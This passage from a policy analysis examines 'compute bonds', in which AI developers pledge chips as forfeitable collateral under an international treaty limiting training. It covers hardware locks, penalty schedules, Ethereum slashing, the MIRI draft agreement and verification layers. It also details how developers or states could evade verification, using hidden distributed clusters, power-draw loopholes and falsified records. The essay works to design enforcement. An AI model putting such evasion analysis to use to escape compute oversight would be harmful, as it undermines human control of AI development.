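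Rivals would also have to trust whoever made the lock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them hard to open. Doing the same with the guarantee processor would be risky, because a bloc could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

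A pledger that can make chips can also escape the agreement by leaving the old chips locked and gradually replacing them with new ones that have no lock. The other parties would have time to respond, but only if they noticed the new production.

### What today's chips can do

Nobody has built a complete flexHEG. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, including built-in enforcement, are the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the controls would take another four years to spread widely enough.

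Petrie and Aarne give a similar range for hardware built into new chips, 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer starts work. They estimate one to four years to add it to the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier. A rule meant to cover all frontier training has to deal with every powerful chip, but a bond might not have to wait for the second stage, because a pledger could post only new chips with locks.

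Existing chips have some of the necessary parts. Nvidia's H100 counts its operations, but Ansari warns that the counters are for debugging and that firmware, the basic software built into a device, can access them. The newer Blackwell chips can protect the data they are processing, but according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), they rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs don't claim to withstand physical attacks. These protections are therefore weakest when the chip's owner wants to break them, which is the situation that matters most to a bond.

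Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update may be able to make some existing chips require regular authorisation. This would probably need the manufacturer's help, because the chips accept only firmware it has signed. If Nvidia controlled the updates, a Chinese pledger would have to trust an American company, and probably the US government as well. Engineers could also add a guarantee processor to existing equipment by replacing the network card that connects it to other machines. Seals and cameras could then reveal tampering with the equipment, but they would not prevent it.

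Checking where a chip is looks more achievable. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Congressman Bill Foster they could carry out the tracking measures in the proposed Chip Security Act. Nvidia's trade association had called the measures "potentially infeasible". The Act, which aims to stop smuggling, is under consideration for the annual US defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Act would also allow other methods, including periodic inspections, so it might not lead to automatic tracking.

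Tracking would help a custodian notice if pledged chips had left a foreign site. It wouldn't allow anyone to turn them off.

### Suspend, transfer or destroy?

Once somebody has power over the chips, the agreement has to say what that person should do with them.

| Penalty | Can a mistake be corrected? | Who might profit from abusing it? | Can the pledger recover the chips by force? |
|---|---|---|---|
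| Suspension | Yes, though lost time is gone | A rival that gains from delay | Yes, unless a lock still works |
| Transfer | Perhaps, if the new holder gives them back | Whoever receives the chips | Yes, but it has to find them first |
| Destruction | Only with replacements | A rival, but not through using the chips | No |

Pledged chips could be suspended with existing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes unplugging a data centre from its main and backup power. Outsiders could confirm this from the site's power use or perhaps from its heat. They could also unplug particular servers and check them with cameras or inspections. Pledged chips should not share a building with computers that do other important work, because cutting power to the site would harm people not involved in the violation.

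A short suspension also costs little if it turns out to be a mistake. Renting 20,000 chips for a week at $4 per chip per hour costs about $13 million, although an outage might cost the developer much more in lost customers. The custodian could therefore suspend the chips while the adjudicator examined a serious accusation, and take them permanently only after a final decision.

Transferring forfeited chips would tempt the recipient to seek a wrongful forfeiture, and a rival could use them to speed up its own AI work. Destroying the chips avoids both problems and ensures that no one can take them back. It wastes valuable equipment, but that may be worth accepting if the pledger is strong enough to retake transferred chips.

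Automatically destroying a whole site's chips after any alarm would be too risky. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each of 20,000 enclosures has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each year, the pledger should expect two false alarms a year. That means losing two chips a year if an alarm destroys only the chip inside its enclosure, but if any alarm destroys the entire bond, an honest pledger has an 86% chance of losing everything within a year.

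### When the pledged chips do the forbidden work

A pledger that keeps using its chips could use them for the training that the agreement is supposed to limit. Training on just the 200,000 chips mentioned above could exceed the limit in under two months. A foreign site makes this harder to hide, because Harack and colleagues would put the equipment for checking computations in the same building.

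The parties could go further and restrict the pledged chips to running finished models for customers. Petrie and colleagues describe limiting chips to small clusters with slow connections to the outside, which would make large training runs impractical. The pledger would still have a lot to lose, as Anthropic's revenue from its compute suggests. But running models is also part of AI research, as Brookings notes, so this restriction wouldn't completely separate harmless work from dangerous work. The device also can't detect how people use its results after they leave the chip.

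Pledging chips as a bond would not slow an honest developer's research much, because the developer could pledge the chips that already serve its customers and keep the rest for training. But it could slow a dishonest developer's secret training. If company A had 40,000 chips and half of them ran abroad under inspection, a secret run of 10^27 FLOP on the other half would take 579 days instead of the 289 it would take on all 40,000, giving inspectors twice as long to find it.

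## What should trigger forfeiture, and who decides?

A pledger should lose its chips only for something that outsiders can prove, and neither the pledger nor its rivals should judge the proof. Ethereum, a blockchain whose operators forfeit deposits for misconduct, has the clearest working rules of this kind. It needs no judge because the misconduct consists of signing two contradictory messages. Very few violations by an AI developer would be as easy to prove.

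### How Ethereum takes deposits

Thousands of computers keep Ethereum's shared record of transactions. Those that write to it, called *validators*, each deposit at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. They take turns proposing blocks of new transactions, vote on the blocks that others propose, and sign every proposal and vote with a secret key. According to Ethereum's guide *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator loses part of its deposit, a penalty called *slashing*, if it signs two different blocks for the same turn, votes for two competing blocks, or casts a vote that would rewrite history it has already voted for.

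Under Ethereum's *Electra* specification, a report of double voting consists of the two signed votes. Any computer can check the signatures, and nobody can forge them without the validator's key. Nobody has to judge the validator's intent, because signing both votes is itself the offence.

Ethereum can therefore punish honest mistakes. *Slashings*, by the data company Rated, counts 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents, the largest of which involved 77. Nearly all of them had an operator who ran the same key on two machines, perhaps to stay online if one failed, according to *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's technical guide eth2book. In September 2025, SSV (2025), a network that helps people run validators, reported that 39 validators in one group had been slashed. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event* (2025) attributed this to operator error and found no fault in the software.

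An isolated mistake of this kind now costs a validator with 32 ETH less than 0.3% of its deposit. The validator immediately loses 1/4096 of the deposit, or about 0.008 ETH. Before the Electra upgrade it lost 1/32, or 1 ETH, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. After this first penalty, Ethereum removes the validator and holds the rest of its deposit for about 36 days, charging it as if it were offline. eth2book estimates that this costs up to 0.083 ETH more on a network of 500,000 validators.

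The penalty is much larger when many validators offend together. On day 18, each offender loses a fraction of its deposit equal to three times the share of all deposits held by validators slashed in the surrounding 36 days. Each loses 3% of its deposit if the offenders hold 1% of all deposits, and all of it if they hold a third, which is enough to threaten the whole network. In a note on these penalties, mikeneuder argued that Ethereum should punish serious attacks heavily without making useful changes too risky for honest validators.

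Ethereum doesn't slash validators for going offline, which could be part of an attack but is usually caused by a broken computer. An absent validator normally loses about as much as it would have earned by voting. Absent validators' deposits start to shrink faster only if so many are offline that the network can't finalise blocks for more than four voting periods, or about 26 minutes.

### What would count as proof against an AI developer?

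*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is detailed enough to test the same approach on AI. MIRI is a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft's limits are much lower than the 10^27 FLOP in the made-up case.

| What the draft restricts | Threshold |
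|---|---|
| Training a new model without approval and monitoring | 10^22 FLOP |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10^23 FLOP |
| Training any new model | 10^24 FLOP |
| Keeping connected chips outside a declared site | More than 16 H100-equivalents |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. At full speed, 16 of them would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, 73 days for 10^23 and two years for 10^24.

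*Exceeding a FLOP limit* is the most important violation but also the hardest to prove. The limit is an exact number, but the developer holds the records of how much computation it did. Even with the records, the parties could disagree. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP is legal with approval if it produces a new model, but illegal if it improves an old one, so the verdict might depend on where the developer got its starting weights. The head of the draft's technical body may also change the limit immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would be a security risk. A bond should therefore apply the limit in force when a run began, and give the developer time to stop if the limit falls.

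MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. FLOP is a proxy for capability that gets worse with time. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in three years could match one that needs 2.7 × 10^25 today. The draft bans some research for this reason, but a bond would be a poor way to enforce the ban, because a committee would decide what counts as forbidden research and could change its mind.

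*Running an unregistered cluster* is easier to establish. Under the draft, governments list their clusters within 120 days, including the chips' serial numbers where they have them, and update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors who find a cluster can count the chips and look them up. The rule can also catch a cheat early, because the cheat has to assemble the chips before it can finish training on them. But the draft treats broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, so a company could break the rule by forgetting about a room of broken chips. A rival could also plant an unregistered cluster to trigger the loss of a $45 billion bond. Seventeen H100s would be enough, and they cost about $530,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have to show both that the chips existed and that the pledger controlled them.

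*Refusing an inspection* leaves good evidence because the inspectors are there to see it. The draft gives a country 24 hours to let them in, during which officials can watch the site and search anyone leaving. Refusal doesn't prove that anything forbidden is inside, since a government might be hiding an unrelated military secret. But if the penalty for refusing were smaller than the penalty for the violation, every cheat would refuse. A pledger that keeps refusing must therefore eventually lose as much as one caught in a violation.

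*Losing contact with a monitored chip* is the easiest event to record and the least informative. If 9% of chips fail each year, the rate McNulty gave for modern data-centre GPUs, 20,000 pledged chips would produce about five failures a day. *EIP-7716*, a draft Ethereum proposal (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024), suggests a better rule, under which the penalty for absence grows when more validators are offline than the recent average. An AI agreement could ignore ordinary failures and send inspectors when thousands of chips lose contact at the same time. It should not take the bond at that point, since a power cut could also be the cause.

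*Releasing a model without agreed tests* would be simple to prove if the bond forbade any public release without a signed certificate from an agreed tester. The draft allows its technical body to test models, but mainly to decide whether the thresholds need changing. A rule that depended on whether the model was "safe" would bring back the ambiguity that caused problems for Anthropic's policy. Even with the certificate rule, the parties would have to agree how much a developer can alter a model before it needs a new certificate, and the rule would miss a dangerous model that its developer used only in-house.

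The table ranks these conditions from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rankings are a judgment, and better inspection technology could change them.

| Condition | How easily outsiders could agree that it happened | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|
| Lost contact with chips | 1 | 5 |
| Refused inspection | 2 | 3 |
| Unregistered cluster | 3 | 2 |
| Release without agreed tests | 4 | 4 |
| Training above the FLOP limit | 5 | 1 |

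The best triggers for forfeiture are probably unregistered clusters and refused inspections, even though the agreement's purpose is to limit training. A developer that can't hide a cluster or turn inspectors away will find it much harder to hide a large training run.

The parties could also borrow Ethereum's method more directly by making developers sign statements that cheating would contradict. Suppose a developer signs a register that places a chip in Oslo, and the chip signs a report from somewhere else on the same day. Anyone could compare the two. The comparison would be only as reliable as the chip's secret key, and it would prove a false declaration, not a forbidden training run, but that might be enough reason to take part of the bond.

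### Machines, experts or votes?

An automatic rule takes effect quickly and leaves no decision-maker for a powerful pledger to intimidate. Patell and Guest consider one called *automatic degradation*, in which a mechanism locks or destroys some of a state's key assets when evidence shows that the state has launched a first strike. In their simplest example, a switch cuts the power to crucial military data centres. They compare this to an escrow with the mechanism as the third party. The states would agree in advance how long the lock lasts and whether the punishment eases over time.

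The danger is that a rival could trigger the punishment by forging evidence of a violation. Forging a signed message may be harder than jamming a signal to hide a real violation. But if the mechanism relies on physical sensors, such as radar or seismic detectors, creating a false alarm may be easier than suppressing every trace of a real attack. The same would be true of a compute bond that relied on heat or power use to find secret data centres. Patell and Guest add that the larger the punishment, the more certain a state would want to be that nobody can fake the trigger. They are also unsure whether to include an emergency override, because a dominant state might use it to escape punishment, but a false alarm could be disastrous without one.

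A panel of experts could recognise a planted cluster or a power cut, but it would be slower, and a pledger might not accept its judgment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses this problem for a council that decides when to relax an agreement. Governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, and may see a council with a broad remit as a threat to their sovereignty. Finke suggests giving the council narrower questions, and a forfeiture panel could work the same way. Experts from rival countries might agree on whether a company controlled more than 16 H100-equivalents at a particular address on 3 March, but not on whether it was endangering the world.

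Treaties usually leave decisions about penalties to a vote of the parties, which a violator may be able to block. The MIRI draft lets its Executive Council make a violator give up AI hardware, which is close to forfeiting a compute bond. But the Council initially consists of the United States and China and can act only by consensus, so either could block its own punishment or a surprise inspection of its own territory. These rules might work against a third country, but they couldn't enforce a bond between the United States and China.

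On Solana, another blockchain, participants can punish a dishonest validator by agreeing to restart the network without the offender's deposit. Helius reports that they have never slashed a validator this way. This may be because the method is, as Helius describes it, slow and hard to coordinate, though it is also possible that no validator has deserved it.

### The Iran deal's reversed veto

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted sanctions. If a participant notified the Council that another had seriously failed to keep the deal, sanctions would "snap back" after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. Patell and Guest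 cite this as a precedent for automatic punishment, since the sanctions returned if the Council did nothing.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline by six months also got four. The sanctions returned at the end of the month, as the rules required.

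Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the European countries had broken the deal themselves and skipped steps in its dispute procedure, and so had no right to trigger snapback. In October they declared that the whole resolution had expired on schedule. The United States faced a similar objection in 2020, when it tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal and most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt.

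Snapback removed the argument about whether to punish Iran, but the parties then argued about who was entitled to trigger it. Sanctions also depend on many governments for enforcement, so a country that rejected the decision could keep trading. A custodian holding chips wouldn't need those governments' help, but it would have to know whose instructions to obey, so the agreement should name the body that decides whether an accusation is valid.

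Copying snapback exactly would be a mistake because any rival could start the forfeiture process, veto any attempt to stop it, and so make an honest pledger forfeit its chips whenever it liked. That risk would be too high for anyone to post a bond. It would be safer to have a neutral panel, on which no pledger has a vote, decide on permanent forfeiture. If a pledger obstructs the process by refusing to appoint its share of the panel or let inspectors in, its chips could still stay off by default until it cooperates.

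### A schedule of penalties

Under the MIRI draft, an accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The treaty banning chemical weapons, on which the draft partly relies, allows ten days for the explanation. Five days seems tolerable for a bond, because the run of 10^27 FLOP in the earlier example would take 100,000 chips about 116 days. A forfeiture schedule could build on these deadlines.

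| Stage | What brings it about | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A party files specific evidence | They keep running while the pledger replies, for up to five days |
| Suspension | The panel finds the reply inadequate, or the pledger turns inspectors away for 24 hours | The custodian switches them off for up to 30 days |
| Partial loss | The panel finds a false declaration or a small unregistered cluster | The pledger loses 10%, and more for each repeat |
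| Total loss | The panel finds a forbidden run or a cluster large enough for one, or the pledger refuses entry for all 30 days | The pledger loses everything |

Other systems use similarly wide scales. Polkadot, another blockchain, takes between 0.01% and 100% of a deposit, depending on how serious the offence is.

A graduated schedule makes mistakes less costly. In the earlier example, no bond would work if an honest developer had a 4% chance each year of losing all of it by mistake. If three-quarters of those mistakes cost only a tenth of the bond, any bond between $41.1 billion and $53.8 billion would work. Partial loss also gives an offender a reason to keep complying, because it still has part of its bond to lose.

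Smaller penalties must still be large enough to deter the violations they punish. At the detection and error rates used earlier, losing 10% of a $45 billion bond would deter only violations worth less than about $2.2 billion. A developer might also split a large violation into small ones, running ten modest clusters instead of one big one. Following Ethereum's rule, the panel should add up related violations and punish them together.

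That rule shouldn't extend to violations by different developers. On Ethereum, simultaneous offences suggest a joint attack. But if two AI developers exceed a limit in the same month, the second may have done so because it discovered the first was cheating. Tripling its penalty would punish it for responding to the danger the agreement was meant to remove.

Suspension needs limits too. Switching off 200,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $576 million in rent at the earlier price of $4 an hour per chip. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, and if each led to a 30-day suspension, the chips might never run. The panel could cap the total days that chips are suspended over unproven accusations, and make any accuser who knowingly submitted false evidence pay for the lost time.

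### Who gets the forfeited chips?

If a rival received the forfeited chips and valued them at $45 billion, an accusation with a 1% chance of success would be worth $450 million to it. Paying the verifier or the panel out of forfeitures would also give them a financial interest in a guilty verdict.

Ethereum destroys the ether it takes, apart from a small reward for reporting the offence. Polkadot has sent forfeited stake to a common pool since March 2026. A pool of forfeited chips could serve hospitals or universities, but whoever ran it would benefit from convictions, and the chips would add to the world's supply of AI computing power. Destroying the chips is still the safest choice. Rivals would gain even then, because their competitor would lose a fifth of its computing power, which is another reason to keep them off the panel.

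Small rewards are less dangerous. Ethereum pays 1/4096 of the offender's deposit for a report, and Rated explains that larger rewards would encourage false ones. The same fraction of a $45 billion bond is about $11 million, which could change an engineer's life but would matter little to a company spending billions on computing. The reward could therefore be limited to individual whistleblowers, excluding rival developers. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum, but its commentary warns that governments may see payment as bribing their citizens to defect. A false report about a data centre would also take weeks of inspection to disprove, whereas Ethereum can reject one almost instantly.

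### Getting the bond back

A pledger could wait until its deposit is released and then cheat, but this is not much of a problem for Ethereum. A validator that leaves voluntarily must wait about 27 hours after its exit to withdraw its deposit, which is usually long enough because contradictory votes are visible immediately. Evidence of a secret training run might take years to appear, so an AI developer's bond should stay in place for a year or two after its obligations end. That would deter secret violations before the bond is released, but not violations afterward.

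The MIRI draft closes this gap by severely penalizing departure. The agreement has no end date. A country may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send its AI clusters abroad to approved control or disable them. In effect, the country pledges all its large clusters and forfeits them by leaving. The draft's commentary mentions stronger barriers, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

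Such a harsh exit rule could encourage secret cheating. With a $45 billion bond and a 50% chance of detection, a country that cheats expects to lose $22.5 billion. If leaving openly forfeits the whole $45 billion, a country that has decided to exceed the limit does better by staying and cheating. A smaller exit charge, perhaps a fifth of the bond, would make leaving openly more attractive and give the other parties a warning. However, a country that expects to gain enough from an open race will pay the charge and leave.

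Finke's proposal would make leaving easier. The agreement runs for five years while a new organisation works out when the limits can safely be relaxed. If the parties can't agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they can extend the agreement for two years or end it. Individual countries can leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took roughly that long to build, and members might need to respond if an outsider started building one.

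A four-month notice period is too short for a bond, because it lasts about 122 days and the forbidden run in the earlier example takes 116. A developer could give notice, secretly start training the same day, and finish just before it was free to leave. The agreement could let the developer leave after four months but hold its chips for longer, so that inspectors still had time to find the run. A fixed end date causes a similar problem. Finke notes that developers who were confident the agreement would expire could spend its last years preparing to race. They could do this without breaking any limit on training.

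Even a clear exit clause may not settle whether a party has left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal. If a pledger announced a similarly disputed exit, it would demand its chips back while other parties told the custodian that the pledger was still bound. The safest instruction to the custodian is to keep the chips running but release nothing until the panel rules.

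When an agreement ends for everyone, the parties could take back their chips in matching batches, as they sent them. Otherwise the first to recover its bond could start training while the others' bonds were still at risk. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, is a precedent for ending an agreement for all members together. One country's notice ended the treaty for everyone within two years. Under a similar rule for compute bonds, a developer that left to recover its own chips would free its rivals' chips too.

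## How would a violation be detected?

A panel can take a developer's chips only if someone brings it evidence, so the verifier has to check what the declared chips did and look for undeclared ones. Checking declared chips is mostly technical, because inspectors know where the chips are and can attach equipment to them, while looking for undeclared chips is closer to police work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as the developer described it, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether the developer has other clusters. A developer that wants to cheat can choose the method least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detecting that method. If a verifier would catch 95% of false reports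 about declared chips but only 20% of hidden clusters, a rational cheater would hide a cluster, and the detection probability that matters to the bond would be 20%.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Any one layer could in principle be enough to answer all four questions, at least for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

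| Layer | What it could establish | How soon it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code and data each chip ran | Years, though some chips already have parts of it |
| Network taps | Whether the data moving between machines fits the declared work | Perhaps months for simple taps, longer for taps on every link |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of samples | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for all the chips' activity | Perhaps months for the devices, but the analysis is unsolved |
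| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an insider knows and will report | Soon |
| Interviews with staff | Anything staff can't lie about consistently | Soon |
| National intelligence | Anything spies or intercepted messages reveal, even without the developer's cooperation | Already in use |

Harack and colleagues think that with a focused effort, engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in months. They expect new features inside the chips, like the locks described earlier, to take years. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious work.

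Features inside the chips would show most clearly what a chip did, but they are only as reliable as their security. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they are.

### Following one training run

Suppose company A declares a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the limit in the made-up case. On 100,000 chips it takes about 58 days. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes a way to check such work with equipment added to existing data centres. Applied to this run, it would go roughly as follows:

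1. Inspectors check the cabling, so that all data entering or leaving the cluster passes through network taps, which copy the traffic.
2. The taps turn each batch of traffic into a *hash*, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, which don't reveal the data.
3. Company A keeps the data itself and a log of what each stretch of it was, such as a particular training step. It also hands over hashes of regular snapshots of the model.
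4. Later, the verifier picks parts of the run at random. Company A has to supply the matching records to a sealed computing facility.
5. The facility checks the records against the hashes. It then starts from one snapshot, repeats the training steps and checks that it arrives at the next.
6. The facility releases little more than a pass or a fail.

Company A can't invent records afterwards, because it committed to the hashes before it knew which parts the verifier would choose. Baker and colleagues trace the idea of re-running random pieces of training to earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit.

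The two sides also have to trust the sealed facility. Harack and colleagues would put it in a neutral data centre. Cankaya would put it inside the developer's own data centre, so that secrets never leave the building, and equip it with at least three small clusters from separate supply chains. Company A would trust one, the verifier another and a third party the last, and no result would leave until all three agreed. Cankaya prefers this to building one chip that both sides trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on that problem and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same principle to the taps.

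Random checks are powerful because the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the run. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of its records, but only a 26% chance if the developer falsified 0.1%. Reaching 95% in the second case takes 3,000 checks. These figures assume that a check always exposes a false record.

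Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya's detailed example covers a customer sending a request to a finished model, which is easier to check than training. Chips exchange far more data during training, so the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or sample its very fast internal network. Engineers are still testing whether they can sample that network. Ansari also judges that checking training from chip logs needs more research.

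Some of the parts work on a small scale. Computers can round the same sum differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers, which could make an honest run look false. Cankaya has reproduced a small model's calculations exactly by recording details such as the software version and how many requests the chips handled together, but the program isn't yet efficient.

Cryptographers have also made progress on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which could show that a calculation was done properly without revealing its contents, and so remove the need for a sealed facility. One system took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of text through a model with 13 billion parameters. On that basis, Cankaya estimates that 100 chips could check a fleet of 200,000 answering customers' requests. If no proof failed in a day, that would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028%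 of the requests broke the rules.

### Work that never appears in the log

Re-running samples can show that company A's log is true, but the log might be incomplete, so the verifier also has to show that the chips had no spare time or energy for unlogged work.

Every calculation uses electricity, so a verifier could look for violations with a power meter, but total energy use doesn't show exactly how much computation was done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy used by one operation on A100 chips varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format but also with the data. The same total could therefore come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because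 hidden work might use a faster format.

The worst case may not be achievable in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 41%. The strictest set of extra checks, which included re-running the declared work under the same operating conditions, reduced the worst case to 5.9%. They measured individual chips in a laboratory and trusted the chips' own energy counters, so results in a real data centre could differ.

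At 5.9%, the equipment could enforce a high limit on computation well, but a low one hardly at all. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 5.9% is equivalent to 5,900 chips working in secret. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would take more than five years to perform 10^27 operations, but only about two days to perform 10^24, the most that the MIRI draft allows for any new model.

Cankaya points out that a failed check could be a false alarm, caused by a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit rather than by cheating. Suppose the verifier re-runs 1,000 samples a day and one in a million fails by accident. An honest developer would then have a 31% chance of at least one failure in a year. The earlier example could tolerate at most a 3.6% risk of wrongful forfeiture, so one failed check should trigger an investigation, never forfeiture. Missing records are stronger evidence of cheating,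 since a developer with $45 billion at stake can afford backup copies.

### Finding clusters that nobody declared

Very large clusters are hard to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), and by a 2023 estimate only about 500 data centres worldwide were above 10 MW. Satellites can easily spot sites of that size, though a developer might disguise or bury one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement. They add that hiding a site from satellites usually takes more money and more accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

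A developer could instead divide the work among many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) calls this a loophole in MIRI's own draft agreement, because each site could stay below the size at which owners must register their chips. A MIRI researcher simulated such networks by extrapolating from published experiments, and MIRI then added a limit on the memory in an unregistered cluster. This limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. MIRI concludes that a cheating developer would need tens of thousands of sites, all visited by technicians, and would be highly unlikely to keep them secret.

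That conclusion depends on the violator respecting the memory limit. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 33,838 sites if the limit were respected, but only 1,313 if a determined state ignored it.

Parshall mainly asks whether the electricity grid would reveal such sites. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and they run day and night. Most businesses use far less power at night. In one sample of 796 buildings with high average consumption, only six had demand anywhere near as steady. Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded,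 and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

Chips are much harder to find if they share a meter with a business that already uses a lot of power. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips this way, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. The table gives the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. The last column is Parshall's worst case for the inspectors, in which small groups of chips can hide within much larger businesses.

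| Size of the secret run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |

America's workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these numbers are realistic for a government policing its own companies. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be much harder to enforce. By the same arithmetic, a cheater would need only two sites, and inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year.

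The figures are less encouraging for an agreement between rivals. Parshall assumes that the meter readings are accurate, that inspectors never miss a cluster they visit, and that the cheater draws its power from the grid. A state that wanted to help its companies cheat could falsify the readings or supply power from a generator. The MIRI draft also caps surprise inspections at 20 a year. Over two years, 40 random visits would have a 20% chance of exposing the run of 10^27 FLOP and a 2% chance of exposing the run of 10^26.

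Inspectors would therefore need leads. Supplier records are one source, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, which would work even if a cheating developer scattered its chips across many sites. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace, because nobody recorded where all of them went.

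People could also reveal a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates detection through spies, leaks and whistleblowers as highly feasible within a year. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting most of the people who built and ran the data centres. If each of 500 insiders had a 1% chance a year of reporting a violation, independently of the others, there would be a 99% chance each year that at least one did. With 50 insiders, the chance would be 39%. A state could lower the risk by picking a small, loyal group. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading developers, so a secret project may also need fewer people each year.

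### Why detection has to come early

Arms-control negotiators use the term *breakout time* for how long a country would need to build a weapon once it stopped complying. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond. For an AI agreement, breakout time is how long a developer that cheated would need to get from what the agreement permits to a dangerous capability.

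The verifier, the panel and the custodian all have to finish before the training run ends. Suppose a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP takes 116 days on 100,000 chips, and inspectors discover it on day 90. If the developer takes five days to reply and the panel takes another 30 to decide, the verdict comes on day 125, nine days after the run ends. Suspending the pledged chips on day 95, when the developer replies, would stop the run only if it was using those chips.

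Late detection can still deter a developer that would break the agreement for commercial gain. The stored hashes would let a verifier check old records with better tools, and the developer would lose its bond if the custodian still held it. But a state that had used the delay to become dominant could ignore the verdict or take its chips back.

Even in the commercial case, early detection makes a smaller bond sufficient. The rule used so far in these calculations assumes that a cheat keeps its gain after losing the bond. Parshall takes a different rule from the theory of inspections, in which a cheat that is caught gains nothing. Cheating then pays only if the chance of being caught is below

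gain / (gain + penalty)

If cheating would gain a developer $20 billion and its bond is worth $45 billion, the chance of detection would have to be above 31% for cheating to lose money on average. That assumes a developer that is caught loses both the gain and the bond. If it keeps the gain, the chance would have to be above 44%. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that a developer forfeits its bond wrongly.

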